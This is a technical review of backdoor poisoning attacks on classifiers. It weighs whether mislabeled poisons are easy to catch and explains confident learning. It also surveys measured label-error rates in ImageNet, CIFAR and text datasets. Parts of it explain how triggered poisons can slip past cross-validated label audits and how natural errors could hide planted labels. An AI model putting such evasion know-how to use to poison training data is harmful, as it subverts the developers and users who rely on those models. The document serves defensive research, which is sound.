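# Natural label errors as cover for deliberately mislabeled training data

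## The claim that mislabeled poisons are easy to catch

A backdoor attack tampers with the data a machine-learning model learns from. The resulting model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern or feature chosen by the attacker, and then it gives the output the attacker wanted. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as photographs labeled "bird" or "truck", or messages labeled "hate speech" or "no hate speech". These examples are expensive to collect and label, so developers often take them from people they do not know, which gives attackers a chance to supply tampered ones.

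The standard example goes back to work by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg in 2017. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, illustrate it with birds. The attacker takes a few ordinary photographs, of ships and dogs and whatever else comes to hand, puts a small black-and-white pattern in one corner of each, gives all of them the label "bird" and slips them into the training set. Training pushes the model to reproduce every label, including these. Nothing about a ship suggests a bird, but the corner pattern goes with "bird" in every planted image, so the model learns to rely on the pattern. From then on it calls anything with that pattern a bird. On photographs without the pattern it does about as well as before, which is why the usual test, accuracy on examples held back from training, reveals nothing. Researchers express the strength of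 a backdoor as its attack success rate: the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the attacker's class. (Tsipras and colleagues leave out test images that belong to that class anyway, since calling a bird a bird proves nothing.)

The ship labeled "bird" is a dirty-label poison, a planted training sample whose label does not match its content. Text can be poisoned the same way. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech that is labeled as containing none.

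A clean-label poison is a planted sample whose label looks correct to a human. Tsipras and colleagues found that the obvious method, putting the corner pattern only on real birds, barely works. The model can already classify the birds correctly, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern. They got the attack to work by making the birds harder for a model to classify but still recognizable to a person, either by blending in some of another class with an image generator or by adding small perturbations computed to mislead a classifier. Even so, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more planted samples and succeed less often than attacks that can change labels. An attacker would accept these disadvantages only if wrong labels were likely to be caught, so much of the case for clean-label attacks depends on the claim that they are.

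In a label-only attack, the attacker changes labels but leaves the images or text as they were. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, describe two situations in which an outsider has only this kind of access. A company may pay crowdworkers to label images it collected itself, or it may train a new model on labels produced by someone else's model. The attacker can't add a trigger pattern to the data, but might be able to use a feature that is already there. In an example from *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, all the training photographs taken on cloudy days have the same label, so the model may learn to treat clouds as a trigger for that label. Jha and colleagues instead use an algorithm to find a set of label changes that imitates the effect of a conventional poisoned dataset on training.

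A label-only poison is a dirty-label poison in which only the label has been changed. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) points out that this leaves the defender no tampered image to find. Someone inspecting a conventional poison can notice both the wrong label and the pattern in the corner of the image. With a label-only poison they see only the wrong label, such as "bird" on a picture of a ship, which a tired annotator could have produced by mistake.

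### Why a wrong label should expose an attack

Tsipras and colleagues write that the inputs standard attacks plant are "often blatantly" mislabeled. They infer that an attack must keep its labels consistent with its images to stay hidden, and they call attacks that don't "very likely to be detected". In an earlier version of the work, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry go further, claiming that even "fairly rudimentary data filtering" would catch the mislabeled inputs.

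The researchers assume that in security-critical uses, somebody filters the training data at least crudely and then inspects whatever the filter flags. A classifier trained on a small trusted set of images can serve as the filter, since it will find the label "bird" very improbable for a picture of a ship. Mislabeled poisons therefore rank near the top of the images to inspect, and a person who looks at them sees that the labels are wrong, becomes suspicious and discovers the attack. The researchers tried this on a poisoned image dataset and did find planted images (a later section covers that experiment). But they had planted the poisons themselves, and they took for granted that someone who saw a wrong label would suspect that it may be part of an attack.

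That step is reasonable if wrong labels are rare. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their clean-label images can look odd, but argue that this matters little because standard datasets contain "an abundance of low quality samples", so a few more are unlikely to make anyone suspicious. They do not extend this argument to labels, and treat a clearly wrong label as suspicious. Yet they also observe that developers justify using untrusted data by pointing out that models tolerate noisy labels, which suggests that those developers expect to find some. If widely used datasets also contain an abundance of wrong labels, the same argument should apply, at least in part, to a ship labeled "bird".

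The claim nonetheless remains common. In the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call dirty-label attacks "naturally amenable" to defenses that check whether labels and images agree, and "often the easiest family to detect". Some of these defenses look for samples that stand apart from the rest of their class in a model's internal representation, and others compare a sample's label with those of its nearest neighbors. The survey also recommends confident learning, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how often samples of each class are labeled as each other class, and which samples are mislabeled. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a new clean-label attack, identifies the mismatch between image and label as the weakness of dirty-label attacks, because it "may raise suspicion during inspection". *HalluProbe*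 (2026) says defenses that search for inconsistent labels work less well on clean-label poisons, which keep their original labels.

The many restatements of this claim add little to the original evidence. *Checkerboard* cites Tsipras and colleagues for its remark about suspicion, and *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) also attributes the point to them. Such agreement shows that the claim has become standard background.

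Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, also think that attacks with changed labels are easier for human inspectors and automatic defenses to find, but they give their own reason, which is that the link between trigger and class is too tight. When every image with the corner pattern is labeled "bird", the model fits the pattern too well and an inspector can notice the connection. They therefore leave some of the patterned images under their true labels. On this account, an inspector notices the attack because the wrong labels follow a pattern, and a single wrong label would be weak evidence of an attack. Natural label errors, which arise without malice from annotators' mistakes, ambiguous content or automatic labeling, make one more wrong label look ordinary, but they don't explain why a group of mislabeled images all have the same checkerboard in the corner.

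### Why it might not

Jha and colleagues most clearly express doubt that mislabeled poisons are easy to catch. On a crowdsourcing platform, anonymous workers of varying quality label images for a small fee, and their labels are noisy. The paper concludes that it is therefore easy for a group of colluding workers to "maliciously label the dataset without being noticed". It cites earlier research for the noise, but the conclusion that the workers would go unnoticed is its own. The paper uses this conclusion to motivate its attack and does not test whether someone looking for the malicious labels would find them.

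Both sides rely on an unsupported assumption about how people react to wrong labels. Tsipras and colleagues assume that a person who sees a wrong label will suspect an attack, while Jha and colleagues assume that a person used to wrong labels will not. Both assumptions are plausible, and which one holds in practice probably depends on the dataset and on what the person is looking for.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes a somewhat different weakness. Companies that outsource image labeling widely regard it as secure, even though they know that some labels will be wrong. They reason that a few errors hardly affect the finished model's accuracy and that previously known backdoor attacks required access to the images. Companies that reason this way may notice wrong labels but have no motive to ask where they came from, because they consider such errors harmless.

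The same paper acknowledges that this tolerance has limits. Its attack keeps the share of falsified labels small, partly because too many would hurt the model's accuracy and partly because a dataset of visibly low quality is itself suspicious. Its account of older attacks also repeats the standard view that their incorrect labels may get noticed and lead to detection. Together, these remarks suggest that natural errors can hide an attack only if the false labels keep the total within what a buyer expects. That is easy for an attack that needs few labels in a dataset with many honest mistakes, but may be impossible for one that needs many labels in a carefully checked dataset. Abbasi and colleagues similarly call dirty-label poisons the easiest to detect but add that many may escape in "large, noisy, or weakly curated datasets". They do not say how noisy a dataset has to be.

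### Seen, recognized, removed

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "catch", which can refer to three different outcomes of a label audit. A label audit is any check of labels before training, whether by people, an algorithm, or people reviewing what an algorithm has flagged. A planted sample is seen if somebody looks at it, recognized if somebody understands that it is malicious, and removed if it is deleted or relabeled, whatever the auditor believes about it.

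Catching a mislabeled poison can mean seeing it, recognizing it as deliberate, or removing it, and none of these guarantees the others. A reviewer who finds a ship labeled "bird" can assume the label was a careless mistake and change it to "ship", which removes the poison without recognizing it. An algorithm can delete a suspicious part of the dataset that no person ever looks at. A reviewer can also recognize one poison and fail to find the rest.

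"Easy to catch" can mean that poisons are easy to see, to recognize as an attack, or to remove, and people who make the claim switch between these meanings. Turner and colleagues use a crude filter to get poisons seen, but when they and others write that a wrong label raises suspicion, they are talking about recognition. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* puts the steps in order when it paraphrases the claim, saying that users can identify the attack from the relation between image and label "when they caught the poisoned samples", which means they must find the samples first. Abbasi and colleagues recommend confident learning for choosing samples "for human review or automated removal", and only the review gives anyone a chance to recognize an attack. The same distinctions apply to doubts about the claim. Jha and colleagues may be right that nobody would notice the malice, but an audit might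 still remove most of the planted labels as ordinary mistakes.

Correcting the label of a label-only poison undoes it completely, because the image was never altered. Correcting the label of a conventional poison leaves the trigger pattern in the corner of the ship image, but the image is now labeled "ship" and should no longer teach the model to associate the pattern with birds. An auditor can make either correction without suspecting an attack, but one who suspects nothing will stop there and train on whatever the audit missed. An auditor who recognizes an attack can also discard everything from the same supplier or look for the trigger.

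Removing many of the poisons does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Dey and Islam assume a defender who has no sign that anyone attacked the dataset and who deletes doubtful samples before training. They judge each audit by training a model on the remaining data, and they found cases in which the audit with the better detection score left more of the backdoor in place.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this claim, and they address different outcomes. Surveys of label errors show how many honest mistakes would surround a planted label, and what kinds. They include no attacker, so they cannot show how an auditor would respond to one. Researchers can use the survey counts to calculate the chance that an audit of a given size reaches a planted sample, and the chance that a wrong label is malicious. These estimates are only as good as their assumptions, especially the assumption that the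 attacker's labels resemble honest mistakes.

Whether auditors recognize a wrong label as deliberate is harder to study. Experiments with human inspectors test this most directly, but they are easy to spoil, because inspectors who know there are poisons to find will read wrong labels differently than they would during routine cleaning. Experiments with automated audits avoid that problem by measuring removal. The experimenters know which samples they planted and can count how many remain, but removing a sample doesn't show that the audit identified it as deliberate. Observations of datasets in use involve real auditors and real errors, which no experiment quite reproduces. However, these observations suffer from selection bias, because poisons that nobody recognized are missing from records of attacks and, if recorded at all, are listed as label errors.

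## How confident learning estimates label errors

A large survey of errors in standard datasets used confident learning to find them, and a defender can run the same method on a dataset that may contain planted labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. It needs no verified labels, only the dataset's existing labels and a classifier's probability for each class on every sample. Any classifier that outputs probabilities will work, but when mislabeled poisons carry a trigger, the choice of classifier can determine whether the method finds them.

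### From probabilities to an error rate

A classifier trained on an image of a ship labeled "bird" may have memorized the label, so its prediction for that image is a poor check on the label. Northcutt and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. They divide the dataset into four parts, called folds, train a model on three of them, and use it to compute probabilities for the fourth. They repeat this until they have held out each fold once, so every sample gets probabilities from a model that did not train on it.

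The model assigns probability $p_j(x)$ to class $j$ for sample $x$. Because the model was trained on the given labels rather than the true classes, $p_j(x)$ estimates how likely $x$ is to be labeled $j$. As long as most labels are correct, the predicted label is also a good guess at the true class.

The next step sets a threshold for each class. For class $j$ it is the average of $p_j$ over the $n_j$ samples labeled $j$:

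$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\ \text{labeled}\ j} p_j(x)$$

Models tend to be more confident about some classes than others. If a model gives almost every image a high probability for "ship", taking the most probable class would misclassify many other images as ships. The threshold for "ship" rises with these inflated probabilities, so an image counts as a ship only if its "ship" probability is at least the average for images labeled "ship".

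The method then builds a table of counts. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of samples labeled $i$ that the model confidently assigns to class $j$, meaning that $p_j(x) \ge t_j$. A sample that reaches several thresholds is counted under the most probable of those classes. A sample that reaches none stays out of the table, which helps with images that belong to no class in the dataset.

Because of these omissions, the rows no longer add up to the number of samples with each label. A calibration step scales every row back up and divides by the size of the dataset, $n$:

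$$Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

$Q_{ij}$ estimates the share of the dataset that is labeled $i$ and truly belongs to class $j$. The diagonal entries, where the two agree, are the correct labels, so the estimated error rate is

$$\rho = 1 - \sum_i Q_{ii}$$

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) ranks samples by normalized margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. A strongly negative margin means that the model assigns a much higher probability to another class. The paper flags the $\rho n$ samples with the lowest margins. By default, the original method instead flags every sample counted off the diagonal of $C$ and uses the margin only to order them.

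Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, with 400 labeled "bird", 300 "ship" and 300 "dog". The thresholds are 0.80 for bird, 0.90 for ship and 0.70 for dog. One image labeled "bird" gets probabilities of 0.04 for bird, 0.93 for ship and 0.03 for dog. It reaches only the ship threshold, so the method adds it to the count of images labeled "bird" but confidently predicted to be ships. Another image labeled "bird" gets 0.55 for bird, 0.05 for ship and 0.40 for dog. It reaches no threshold, so the method leaves it out of the table.

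| Given label | Images | Predicted bird | Predicted ship | Predicted dog | Bird, after scaling | Ship, after scaling | Dog, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 400 | 270 | 12 | 18 | 360 | 16 | 24 |
| Ship | 300 | 5 | 240 | 5 | 6 | 288 | 6 |
| Dog | 300 | 16 | 4 | 180 | 24 | 6 | 270 |

In the first row the method has counted 300 of the 400 images, so scaling multiplies each count by 400/300. After scaling, the diagonal entries add up to 918 of the 1,000 images, which gives an estimated error rate of 0.082, or 82 wrong labels. Ranking by margin would flag the 82 images with the lowest margins. The first of the two images above has a margin of 0.04 − 0.93 = −0.89 and would be near the top of a list that starts with the lowest margin, while the second has a margin of +0.15. The default rule would flag only the 60 images counted off the diagonal before scaling.

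The table also shows which mistakes are common. The scaled "bird" column adds up to 390 images, so the 24 labeled "dog" are about 6% of the birds in this dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Northcutt and colleagues used this method to estimate that 645 images of missiles are labeled "projectile", the broader category that missiles belong to.

### What the method assumes about mistakes

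Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise: the chance of a wrong label depends on what the sample truly is and on nothing else about it. In symbols,

$$P(\text{label } i \mid \text{true class } j,\ x) = P(\text{label } i \mid \text{true class } j)$$

The assumption allows every pair of classes to have its own error rate. In the 2021 survey of test sets, for example, an image of a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player". But the assumption also means that a tiger half hidden in tall grass is no more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than a tiger in plain view.

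The assumption that the chance of a label error depends only on an example's true class is implausible, and tests on real labels reject it. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) use a theoretical hypothesis test to conclude that noise in real datasets is unlikely to be class-conditional. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examines human errors in CIFAR-10N, a relabeled version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It compares them with artificial errors that ignore the features of the image, and rejects the hypothesis that the two are alike with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. These tests don't measure how much the assumption harms an estimate. Confident learning can still find many errors whose probability varies from image to image, as long as the model recognizes what the images show.

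The alternative is instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error depends on the individual sample. Diochnos (2026) surveys several versions for two-class problems in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. In Massart noise, each sample has its own error probability, but none exceeds a fixed limit below one half. Tsybakov noise allows probabilities arbitrarily close to one half, for example near the boundary between the classes, provided that such samples are rare enough. In both versions, any given sample is more likely to receive the correct label than the wrong one. If the wrong label is more likely for some kind of image, collecting more labels for those images only adds evidence for the wrong label.

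A triggered poison breaks the class-conditional assumption because a ship is labeled a bird only if it has a black-and-white pattern in the corner. It also violates the milder limits of Massart and Tsybakov, since few if any unpoisoned photographs contain the attacker's pattern, and so nearly all the images that do are mislabeled. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise because a random process selects the samples that noise can corrupt, whereas a poisoner chooses them, within a fixed budget. Confident learning doesn't model that choice, and the controlled tests in *Confident Learning* don't include it. Northcutt and colleagues switched CIFAR-10 labels at random, using a rate for each pair of classes, so these errors satisfied the class-conditional assumption by construction.

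### When the method is exact and when it fails

Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions confident learning finds exactly the mislabeled samples. The simplest theorem assumes ideal probabilities, meaning that for every dog the model outputs the true rates at which dogs receive each label. It also assumes that dogs get the label "dog" more often than any other label, and that no other class gets the label "dog" at a higher rate than dogs do. The same must hold for every class. Under these assumptions, the samples counted off the diagonal are the label errors, and the calibrated table is correct up to rounding.

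No real model is ideal, so a second theorem allows an error in every probability, provided that no error moves a probability across its threshold. The formal statement also specifies how the errors are distributed. The theorem keeps the condition that no other class receives a label at a higher rate than the class the label belongs to, and it assumes that no sample reaches two thresholds at once. In the paper's example, an image of a dog is labeled "fox". The thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog, and the ideal probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. Confident learning will identify the image as a dog as long as the model's actual probability stays below 0.6 for fox and above 0.8 for dog. The two ideal probabilities add up to 1.1, so no classifier could produce them, but the example shows how much error the thresholds tolerate.

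Confident learning can misjudge a sample when the image is unusual. After people checked the flagged samples in the survey of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues looked at cases where the given label was correct. One was a cropped photograph showing only part of an antique sewing machine. Another showed an airplane from the cockpit, with part of the nose, the runway and some grass in view. In both cases, the model gave a higher probability to another class. The method can make two kinds of mistake with its thresholds. The probability of a wrong class can reach that class's threshold, as presumably happened here, or the probability of the true class can fall short of its threshold, so that a real error goes uncounted.

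The accuracy of these estimates varies with the data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares the method with a rival on samples whose true labels are known, and reports estimates of 70% to 101% of the true error rate. In a case with 20% random errors, the method estimated 22.9% when the true figure was 19.7%, because it also flagged correct labels. Errors of this size are tolerable for a rough estimate of how noisy a dataset is.

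### Why cross-validation does not protect against a trigger

Cross-validation prevents a model from memorizing the sample it has to judge by holding that sample out of training. But if deliberately mislabeled samples share a trigger, the model can still learn to associate the trigger with the wrong label from the other samples left in the training data.

Suppose an attacker adds 20 ships with the corner pattern to the invented dataset, all labeled "bird". Each fold contains about five of them, so the model that scores those five has trained on the other 15, where the pattern always appears with the label "bird". If the model learns this association, it will confidently predict "bird" for the five held-out ships. The prediction will match the planted label, so confident learning will count these ships as correctly labeled. Using more folds makes detection slightly harder, because with 20 folds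 each model would train on about 19 of the 20 planted ships.

The attacker's 20 wrong labels can lower the estimated error rate. With the thresholds and all other counts unchanged, if the models do not learn the pattern and recognize the ships, all 20 images go into the cell for images labeled "bird" and predicted to be ships, and the estimate rises from 8.2% to 10.6%. If the models do learn the pattern, the 20 images go into the diagonal cell for birds, and the estimate falls to 8.0%. In that case, the poisoned images also have margins close to +1, which puts them at the bottom of the list of samples to check.

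The second theorem doesn't apply here, because the pattern pushes the probability for "ship" below its threshold and the probability for "bird" above its own. The model may still be predicting labels correctly, since ships with this pattern are labeled "bird". Confident learning goes wrong when it treats this prediction as evidence of what the image shows.

The attack can also evade the default rule when the trigger does not fully determine the model's prediction. Let $q$ be the share of patterned ships labeled "bird", with the rest correctly labeled "ship". A model that has learned these proportions perfectly assigns a patterned ship probabilities of $q$ for bird and $1-q$ for ship. The default rule flags the planted label only if $1-q$ reaches the ship threshold, which is 0.90 in the example, so $q$ must be 0.10 or less. In the standard attack, $q$ is 1. An attacker who leaves some patterned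 images under their true labels, as in the label-smoothed attack of Peng and colleagues, might have a $q$ of 0.7. The probabilities are then 0.7 for bird and 0.3 for ship. Neither reaches its threshold, so the table does not include the sample.

A natural error usually lacks such support. When a tired annotator labels an ordinary ship "bird", the image resembles hundreds of others, nearly all labeled "ship", so the held-out model gives "bird" a low probability. Confident learning can therefore be good at finding honest mistakes and bad at finding planted ones in the same dataset, and its success with honest mistakes is no evidence of how well it finds planted ones.

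Some natural errors are exceptions because they repeat. Diochnos notes that labels produced by an earlier model can be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the data, and a new model trained on them may learn the bias and confirm it. In their survey of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ImageNet. They ran standard pretrained models on 1,428 images for which human reviewers had agreed on a correction. None of the models had trained on these images. NASNet-large predicted the original wrong label for 19.6% of them, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller ResNet-18, and was also worse at predicting the corrected label (66.3% against 82.4%). Larger networks may pick up systematic labeling mistakes more readily, but the paper leaves open whether that or years of tuning against these same images is responsible. The comparison also includes only errors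 that confident learning flagged, so it omits any mistakes that the model used to flag errors reproduced with confidence.

### What the trigger needs, and which models avoid it

The argument depends on the models learning the trigger, which requires enough poisons. A held-out poison is like a triggered test image, so the attack success rate roughly indicates how many poisons would pass. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), two dirty-label attacks each poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on triggered images dropped to 19.9% for one and 49.6% for the other, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 86%. When the attacks poisoned 5%, accuracy on triggered images was 12.9% and 10.7%, close to the 10% a model would get by assigning every image to one class. Under the weaker attack at 1.5%, the model still classified about half of the triggered images correctly, so cross-validation would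 probably expose many of its poisons. The comparison isn't exact, because each model in a four-fold audit trains on only three quarters of the poisons. An auditor may also use a different architecture or train for less time than the eventual developer.

If an attacker uses few poisons, the trigger may be too weak for the audit's models to learn. The poisons then look like ordinary label errors, and confident learning should flag many of them. But the final model may not learn the trigger either, in which case the attack fails regardless of the audit. The attacker benefits mainly when the backdoor works, which is also when cross-validation is least reliable.

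The pattern also has to be easy for a network to learn and consistent across the poisoned samples. Attackers choose their triggers for this, and mislabeling helps them because nothing else in a picture of a ship predicts the label "bird". *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) finds that networks learn backdoored samples faster than clean ones. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) uses the same tendency to detect poisons. It mixes randomly labeled clean images into the training data, which breaks the normal relation between content and label, so the resulting model fails on clean samples but still fits the poisoned ones. The samples whose labels it predicts correctly are then the suspects. Confident learning instead looks for errors among labels to which a model assigns low probability.

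A label-only poison adds no pattern to the image, so the held-out model has no shortcut to the planted label unless the attacker uses a feature already in the image, such as clouds. The argument about triggers therefore mostly doesn't apply to label-only attacks that don't use such a feature.

Finally, the model has to have been trained on the suspect labels. A defender can avoid this by computing the probabilities with a classifier trained on a small trusted set or on other data. Such a classifier hasn't been trained on examples that pair the pattern with "bird", so it will most likely classify the patterned ship as a ship, and the rest of the procedure then works as intended. However, it may be less accurate on the dataset's own classes, so it may flag more correct labels and miss more accidental errors.

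Dey and Islam measured how much the source of the model matters, using a simpler check that compares each label with the labels of similar images. Their score was the probability that a random planted label looks more suspicious than a random untouched one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a dataset where the attack aimed to get dogs classified as cats, the check scored 0.546 when similarity came from a network trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that had seen none of the labels. Retraining the first network on clean labels raised its score to 0.995, which shows that the poisoned training labels, not the architecture, caused the low score. The result does not test the argument about triggers and cross-validation, because the attack changed only labels and the first network had trained on the same labels it was used to check.

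A pretrained model is safe only if the defender doesn't then fit it to the suspect labels. A common approach is to keep such a model fixed and train a small classifier on its output, but if that output encodes the corner pattern, the classifier can still learn to associate the pattern with "bird". A defender who has no independent model but knows where each sample came from could put everything from one supplier into the same fold. The model judging that supplier's images would then have trained on none of its poisons, so it would not have learned the trigger unless the attacker had also planted samples through someone else.

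## Measured label errors in image and text datasets

A planted wrong label can pass for an honest mistake only if honest mistakes are fairly common and some of them look like the planted one. Researchers have measured the rate of honest mistakes in many studies. They have paid less attention to what the mistakes look like, although several of these studies include enough detail to work some of it out.

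### A survey of ten datasets

Northcutt and colleagues surveyed the test sets (examples held back from training) of ten standard image, text and audio datasets. They used confident learning to flag probable errors, then showed flagged samples to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers independently judged each sample, with examples of the given class and the class that confident learning suggested. Each worker said whether the sample showed the given label, the suggested label, both or neither. The researchers counted a sample as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

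Six of the ten datasets matter most here:

| Dataset | Content | Samples | Flagged | Checked by workers | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
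| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Movie reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |

For Amazon Reviews, the workers checked a random selection of the flagged samples, and the researchers scaled up the result. ImageNet's creators never published the labels of its test set, so the survey uses the validation set, as most researchers do. The error rates average 3.3% across all ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of about 50 million sketches.

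Human workers confirmed an average of 51% of the label errors that confident learning had flagged, but on CIFAR-10 they confirmed only 54 of 275. Counting every flag as an error would have put CIFAR-10's error rate at 2.75%, about five times the confirmed figure. On 20news, nearly all the flags were correct.

These rates are lower bounds, because the workers never saw the samples that confident learning had left unflagged. For ImageNet, experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from each class (66 classes had no flagged image), spending 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five. They judged 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones to be errors. About 89% of ImageNet's validation images are unflagged, so the errors among them add roughly 14 percentage points, raising the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. The survey includes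 no such review for the other nine datasets, so it does not show how far their true error rates exceed the confirmed ones.

### Wrong, incomplete and disputed labels

With an error rate of 20%, ImageNet looks like excellent cover for a ship labeled "bird". But the survey counts several quite different things as errors, and many of them are not wrong in the way that label is wrong. The workers' answers allow a breakdown:

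| Dataset | Confirmed errors | Majority for the suggested label | No majority | Both labels fit | Neither label fits | Majority for the suggested label, as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 18 | 32 | 0 | 4 | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 318 | 210 | 20 | 37 | 3.18% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 2,916 | 1,428 | 598 | 597 | 293 | 2.86% |
| 20news | 82 | 22 | 43 | 12 | 5 | 0.29% |
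| IMDB | 725 | 173 | 552 | – | – | 0.69% |
| Amazon Reviews (checked selection) | 732 | 302 | 430 | – | – | 1.61% |

The last column is simple arithmetic on the survey's counts, with the Amazon figure scaled up from the selection.

A photograph of a computer mouse often also shows a keyboard and a desk. All three have their own ImageNet class, but each image gets only one label. A worker who answered "both" was not counted as supporting the given label, so the 2,916 ImageNet errors include 597 images whose label names something in the picture. The expert review also counted images that both labels fit as errors. They account for 9.1 percentage points of the 16.0% error rate among unflagged images. Leaving such images out and weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by size lowers the experts' estimate for ImageNet from about 20% to about 9%. Counting only images where the experts chose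 the suggested label over the given one lowers it to about 5%.

On CIFAR-10, the workers agreed on a different label for only 18 images in 10,000. They reached no majority on 32 others, presumably because images of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to make out. On IMDB, they reached no majority on 552 movie reviews. The dataset has only two classes, positive and negative, and five people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so at least one worker must have declined to call each of these reviews simply positive or negative. The reviews are probably mixed, and it would be an exaggeration to call their labels mistakes.

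An inspector can immediately see the correct label for a ship labeled "bird", so the comparable natural errors are those for which a majority chose the suggested label. CIFAR-10 has very few of these. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, described in the previous section, poisoned at least 1.5% of CIFAR-10, about eight times the share of such errors that the survey confirmed. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different parts of the dataset and the survey's is a lower bound. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 offer more cover. Disputed and incomplete labels mainly help an attacker who picks suitable images, such as a photograph that shows both a desk and a monitor.

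An agreed correction can replace a label that was nearly right, such as ImageNet's "projectile" for a missile, and the survey does not rate how obvious each error is. Its count of agreed corrections may also be somewhat high. When crowd workers and experts judged the same flagged images, the workers chose the suggested label for 24.7% and the experts for 17.7%. The experts more often said that neither label fit, perhaps because they knew of a better one that the form didn't offer.

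### Relabeling ImageNet

ImageNet's creators collected images by searching the web for each class and then paid crowd workers to check the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many of the label errors to this check. Workers judged whether a single proposed label was valid for an image without seeing any alternatives, so they had little to help them notice when a search had returned the wrong animal.

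*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) examines the class "tiger cat" in detail. The official definition is a cat with a striped coat. The class does contain striped house cats, but it also contains small wildcats from Central and South America, which are also called tiger cats, and many tigers, which have their own class. The tigers were mislabeled because of the class's name, not because an annotator was tired.

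Kisel and colleagues also had an expert relabel the validation images of four classes from the weasel family. The expert found 68% of the "mink" labels correct, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". That 2% is a single image, and 80% of the images in the class show domestic ferrets. Crowd workers in an earlier study had missed many of these mistakes. Untrained people tend to make the same mistake about a ferret, so taking a majority vote among more of them does not remove it.

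An average error rate doesn't show this unevenness. Wrong labels are nearly the norm in the "black-footed ferret" class, so one more domestic ferret there would go unnoticed, but a ship would still stand out. How well natural errors hide a planted label therefore depends at least as much on the pair of classes involved as on the dataset's overall error rate.

Several groups have tried to correct ImageNet's validation labels, and their corrections often conflict. Kisel and colleagues found that 57.2% of the images had been reviewed by more than one study, but that the studies agreed on the label for only 33% of all validation images. The original label was right for nearly 94% of the images they agreed on. Much of the conflict arises because the studies interpreted class definitions differently. As a result, careful reviewers following different protocols can disagree about whether a label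 is an error.

The most thorough attempt so far is Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups so that they could compare similar ones, and had them draw boxes around the objects that a viewer notices straight away. The annotators covered all 50,000 validation images, and about 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. The paper's counts divide the images as follows:

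| What the new labels show | Images | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| One label fits, and it matches the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several labels fit, and the original is among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One label fits, and the original is a different one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels fit, and the original is not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class fits | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to the 12%. Counting incomplete labels as errors too would raise the figure to 43%, so the definition of an error affects the result far more than any annotation mistakes do. The images most like a ship labeled "bird" are those with one fitting label that differs from the original. They make up 5.5%, close to the 5% implied by the 2021 expert review, which is some evidence that both figures are about right.

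The paper's examples range from obvious errors to ones that are hard to spot. One image labeled "pier" plainly shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-specialist. The annotators settled that case by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

They also rewrote class names and definitions that misdescribed the images, which affects the error count. According to Kisel and colleagues, every validation image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak, so these labels are either all wrong or all right, depending on whether the class is defined as canoes or kayaks.

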